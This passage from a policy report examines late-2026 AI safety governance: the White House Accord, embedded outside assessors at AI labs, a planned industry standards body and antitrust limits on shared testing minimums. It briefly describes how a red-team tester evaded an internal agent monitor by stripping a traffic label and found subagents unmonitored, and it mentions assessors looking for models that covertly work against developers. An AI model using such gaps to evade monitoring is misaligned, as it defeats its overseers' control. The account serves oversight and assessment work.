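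The EU code limits this problem because no signatory can weaken the shared text alone. It also commits each signatory to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, so a company can't comply with a minimal one. Companies that want weaker obligations must instead influence the shared text, and they will have chances to do so because the AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years.

Saying nothing does not fully protect a company either. SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover, and a nuisance claim can succeed against a company that never promised anything. Consumer-protection law gives companies more reason to stay quiet, since a company that makes no claims about its testing can hardly mislead anyone with them, but it may lose customers who want reassurance.

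Some of the promises that companies no longer make would have meant little, because there was no penalty for breaking them. A company that still promises four weeks of testing after its lawyers have considered the penalties probably means it, so its rivals have better reason to believe it and to test for as long themselves. So far, however, SB 53 makes testing time enforceable only if a company chooses to specify it, and the EU code gives a testing time only as an example.

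## The White House Accord, outside assessors and the planned standards body

Three American arrangements from late 2026 could have set a firm minimum testing time: a pact between AI developers and the White House, a plan to place outside assessors in the companies, and a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up. As of early December, none had a published minimum.

### The Accord and its deadlines

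President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

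The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main terms. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too
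4. set up an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. If a company's procedure gave testers two days with each model, an auditor could confirm that they got two days without assessing whether that was enough. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could still set a minimum testing time.

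The Accord's terms include no penalty for companies that break them. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the question of enforcement before the White House released the text. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the deal as "police yourselves". A company that broke the Accord could still be sued if its assurances misled the public, which is one of California's claims against OpenAI. The text also suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law.

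On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

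Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still calls the Accord nonbinding, but the deadlines make it easier to see whether companies do what they promised. The Seoul commitments had the most effect on the publication of safety frameworks, for which they set a deadline.

A company's deadline for hiring its auditor is a month before its deadline for having minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have little to measure the company against. The board committee could also review compliance before those standards are in place.

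The first deadline probably changes little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both chief executives had promised before signing to admit outside assessors. The other four companies are a better test of the Accord's effect. If several of them hire their first auditor in the last weeks of December, the Accord will be the most likely reason. Those hires would show that the Accord changed who checks the companies, but not that it changed how long anyone tests.

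### What assessors can find from inside

Anthropic's promise came from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei published on 12 September. Holland & Knight divides his proposal into three steps. Companies would first host independent evaluators. Those in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to development, and finally governments around the world would coordinate too. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

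Amodei promised that an outside team would get desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the staff who assess risks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea without committing to anything.

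METR had tried this kind of work at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The system checked only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and changing one setting removed the label. METR also found that the system wasn't monitoring subagents, which are agents started by other agents. Some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester with remote access to the finished model would probably have missed them.

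In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will run separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
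- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them.

Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can question the researchers responsible. OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the Accord. However, Altman had promised this access before the Accord existed, and the announcement came in the same week as California's lawsuit, so the Accord is at most one of several causes of the agreements.

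### How long they stay and when they come

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* compares three ways to set the length of an assessment.

| Length | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Both sides can plan their staff and costs | Time may run out before the assessors have finished |
| Flexible, until the assessors meet agreed goals | Assessors can follow up what they find | The two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient |
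| Continuous | Assessors can follow changes and check repairs | It takes the most staff, and assessors may grow too close to the company |

METR and Redwood Research encountered the problem with fixed periods when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and OpenAI agreed to the extra visits. The agents involved had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which would take a person about 146 eight-hour days to read at one message a minute. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and they couldn't question the model involved.

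The paper recommends continuous assessment because developers change their systems often. Suppose assessors visit for three weeks in every 13, and a fault appears at a random time and lasts two weeks before someone happens to change that part of the system. A visit would overlap with the fault only 38% of the time (5/13), and the assessors would still have to notice it.

Some American industries already have permanent inspectors. A slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present, each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and bank examiners work full-time at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Those inspectors have legal authority, while METR and Apollo are at OpenAI by invitation. METR and Apollo are still more independent than the Boeing employees who did some of the FAA's checking.

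If assessors don't stay permanently, someone has to decide when they visit. A company that chooses the date can invite them when it expects good results. Regular visits avoid this but give staff time to prepare. Visits can also follow particular events, such as a large increase in a model's abilities or a serious incident, but then the assessors depend on the company to report these events. Surprise visits give the most realistic picture but are the hardest to arrange, because a developer may need time to vet visitors and prepare secure equipment.

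A permanent team could reduce the conflict between testing and speed. Each extra week of testing at the end of a project delays the release by a week, but a permanent team can test the model during training without delaying it. This would also address Marius Hobbhahn's objection that testing just before release starts too late.

The company still has to test the version it is about to sell, but the paper leaves out those final tests because outsiders can usually do them remotely. A developer could have assessors on site all year and still give final testers only a week. ITPro's account of OpenAI's agreements doesn't mention a minimum period before release or any power to delay a release.

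The paper proposes that assessors put pressure on a company that ignores them by taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency. The Accord's board committees could act as that oversight body, since the external auditor already reports to them.

### Who may publish

An assessor's finding that a developer rushed its tests can hurt the developer's reputation only if the assessor discloses it. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. The assessors would control the text, and the developer could remove only narrow categories of sensitive information. The assessors would state whether these redactions affect their conclusions.

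Amodei proposed similar limits. A company could remove material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Test dates could be withheld as commercially sensitive information. They may reveal when a company plans to launch a model, so the company has a legitimate reason to keep them secret before release. That reason mostly disappears afterward, so an agreement could let the assessors publish the dates then. This would provide much of the missing record of testing times.

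The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the assessment's purpose and dates. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would remove most of the pressure to test properly.

Companies can accept more openness than this. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without needing their approval, even though all four had given it private information. At OpenAI, Goodfire will publish what it finds, but its main audience is the company's own researchers.

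### Who pays

An assessor that depends on a developer's money has a reason to soften its criticism. The paper endorses minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, under which assessors disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the result. It also suggests a waiting period before an assessor can take a job with a developer it has examined or with that developer's competitors.

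These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an assessor on a fixed fee may still want next year's contract. Investors can also create conflicts. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's 2025 funding round, so Goodfire, one of the assessors inside OpenAI, has money from OpenAI's main rival.

The best evidence on how much it matters who pays an auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their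 pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model. Still, the experiment suggests that the Accord is mistaken in letting each company hire its own auditor, much as European device makers choose their certifiers. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let an independent organisation assign the auditors.

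### The plan for a standards body

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might be able to do that. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before their public release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers.

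The other known details of the plan come from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't get enough support inside the Trump administration.

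FINRA's authority comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and punishes those that break the rules. A broker that finds the rules too strict can't resign and keep doing the same business, and no competitor can win customers by refusing to join.

| Feature | FINRA | The planned AI body |
|---|---|---|
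| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, as far as is known |
| Government oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most rules and can overturn penalties | None planned |
| Subject of the rules | How brokers treat customers, qualify their staff and keep records | Testing before release, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and exclusion from the industry | Not announced |
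| Funding | Mostly fees from members | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal |

The AI body would therefore resemble FINRA in its funding and its industry-written rules, but it would lack the features that make brokers obey FINRA.

Government oversight also limits how far a self-regulator can favour its own members. In 1996, the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who had kept trading costs artificially high. The dealers had too much influence over the organisation that was supposed to supervise them. Oversight protects members as well. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

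The AI body could still create penalties by contract. Suppose each member agreed to pay $50 million for releasing a model before the required tests were complete. If a company had annual revenue of $50 billion and a new model would raise that by 10%, releasing three weeks early would bring in about $290 million. The company would come out ahead even if it were certain to pay the fine. To deter this, the fine would have to be several times larger, and a company that objected could leave the body.

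A developer that left the standards body would lose sales if large companies or insurers accepted only models that the body had certified. This would work much like the FAA refusing a certificate, except that the pressure would come from buyers. There is no sign yet that buyers would insist on certification.

The planned standards body is the most likely of the three arrangements to produce a minimum testing time, because its intended tasks include standards for testing before release. But any minimum would bind only its members.

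### Why an agreement on testing time is legally risky

A court that treated an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output could treat a shared minimum testing time the same way. If rivals agree to hold back finished models for four weeks, they keep those products off the market for that time, regardless of what testing is done.

Holland & Knight cites a case in which the defence resembles the argument for protecting testing time. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't let an industry decide for itself that competition is harmful.

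The courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements among competitors to go slowly, because these can delay safety improvements too. In 1969, the Justice Department accused America's largest carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting it.

A shared standard is easier to defend if it specifies the evidence developers must produce instead of how long they must test. Amodei suggests checkpoints at which a model that shows a dangerous ability must pass certain alignment tests before its developer can continue. A company that tests efficiently can pass sooner, so the rule doesn't directly restrict output. DO-178 takes the same approach to aircraft software. Testing periods could still shrink under such a rule, but it could prevent companies from shortening them by skipping tests.

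Amodei's other suggestions for coordination carry more risk. They include limits on the computing power companies use for training and on the use of AI to improve AI, which would directly restrict what each company can develop.

### Existing protection and a possible exemption

Holland & Knight warns that existing law gives companies only partial protection. The main statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh a joint research project's benefits against its harm to competition rather than condemn it automatically. If the companies notify the authorities before the project starts or soon after, anyone who sues them can recover only actual damages instead of the usual three times that amount.

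The Act doesn't protect agreements that limit members' independent research, except to prevent the theft of confidential information. Three companies could therefore share the cost of developing a test with some confidence that the Act covers them, but it wouldn't cover a promise to slow down their separate projects.

It also gives some protection to organisations that write standards, if they are open to outsiders, balance different interests and allow appeals. A body controlled by three companies might not qualify. Even if it did, the protection would cover the body but not the participating companies.

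Working with the White House doesn't solve the antitrust problem either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, the Supreme Court held that government officials' approval gives no immunity unless Congress has authorised it. If the Accord's signatories agreed on a four-week wait at one of their regular meetings, the presence of officials would not make the agreement legal.

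Amodei therefore suggests that some coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Holland & Knight also considers a possible congressional exemption important. A narrow exemption could cover only minimum periods and methods for safety testing, require an agency to approve the text, and ban any discussion of prices. That would let rivals protect testing time without letting them divide up the market.

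Competition law generally lets companies campaign together for legislation, so the three developers could jointly ask Congress to require four weeks of testing even if they couldn't safely promise it to one another. A law would also bind developers that refused to join the standards body.

### The risk of shutting out smaller rivals

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to those companies writing them. Cohere competes with them, so he has an interest in the matter, but his concern is reasonable.

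The cost of meeting a standard can exclude a small company. Required tests that cost $20 million per model would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% at one that earns $100 million. The large company might welcome the standard for that reason alone. A standards body could reduce the problem by requiring expensive tests only for the most capable models, which few small companies build.

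Established companies can also use their votes to keep competing products out of a standard. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit filled a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with people they had recruited to vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court later ruled that a plastic conduit manufacturer could sue for its losses, even though the steel makers had broken none of the association's rules.

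Open membership and a right of appeal would make such abuses harder. They would also help protect testing time, because every developer that stays outside the body puts pressure on those inside to shorten their testing.

### The Paris call

Cohere did join the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI also signed in November. BetaKit reports that ten AI companies backed it, along with the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards.

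The declaration remains open to new signatories, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed it. Google and Meta have promised outside checks of their safety controls under the Accord, but they have not joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the declaration's promise to let outsiders test the models themselves. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration's promises, and "some" independent testing could mean a few days.
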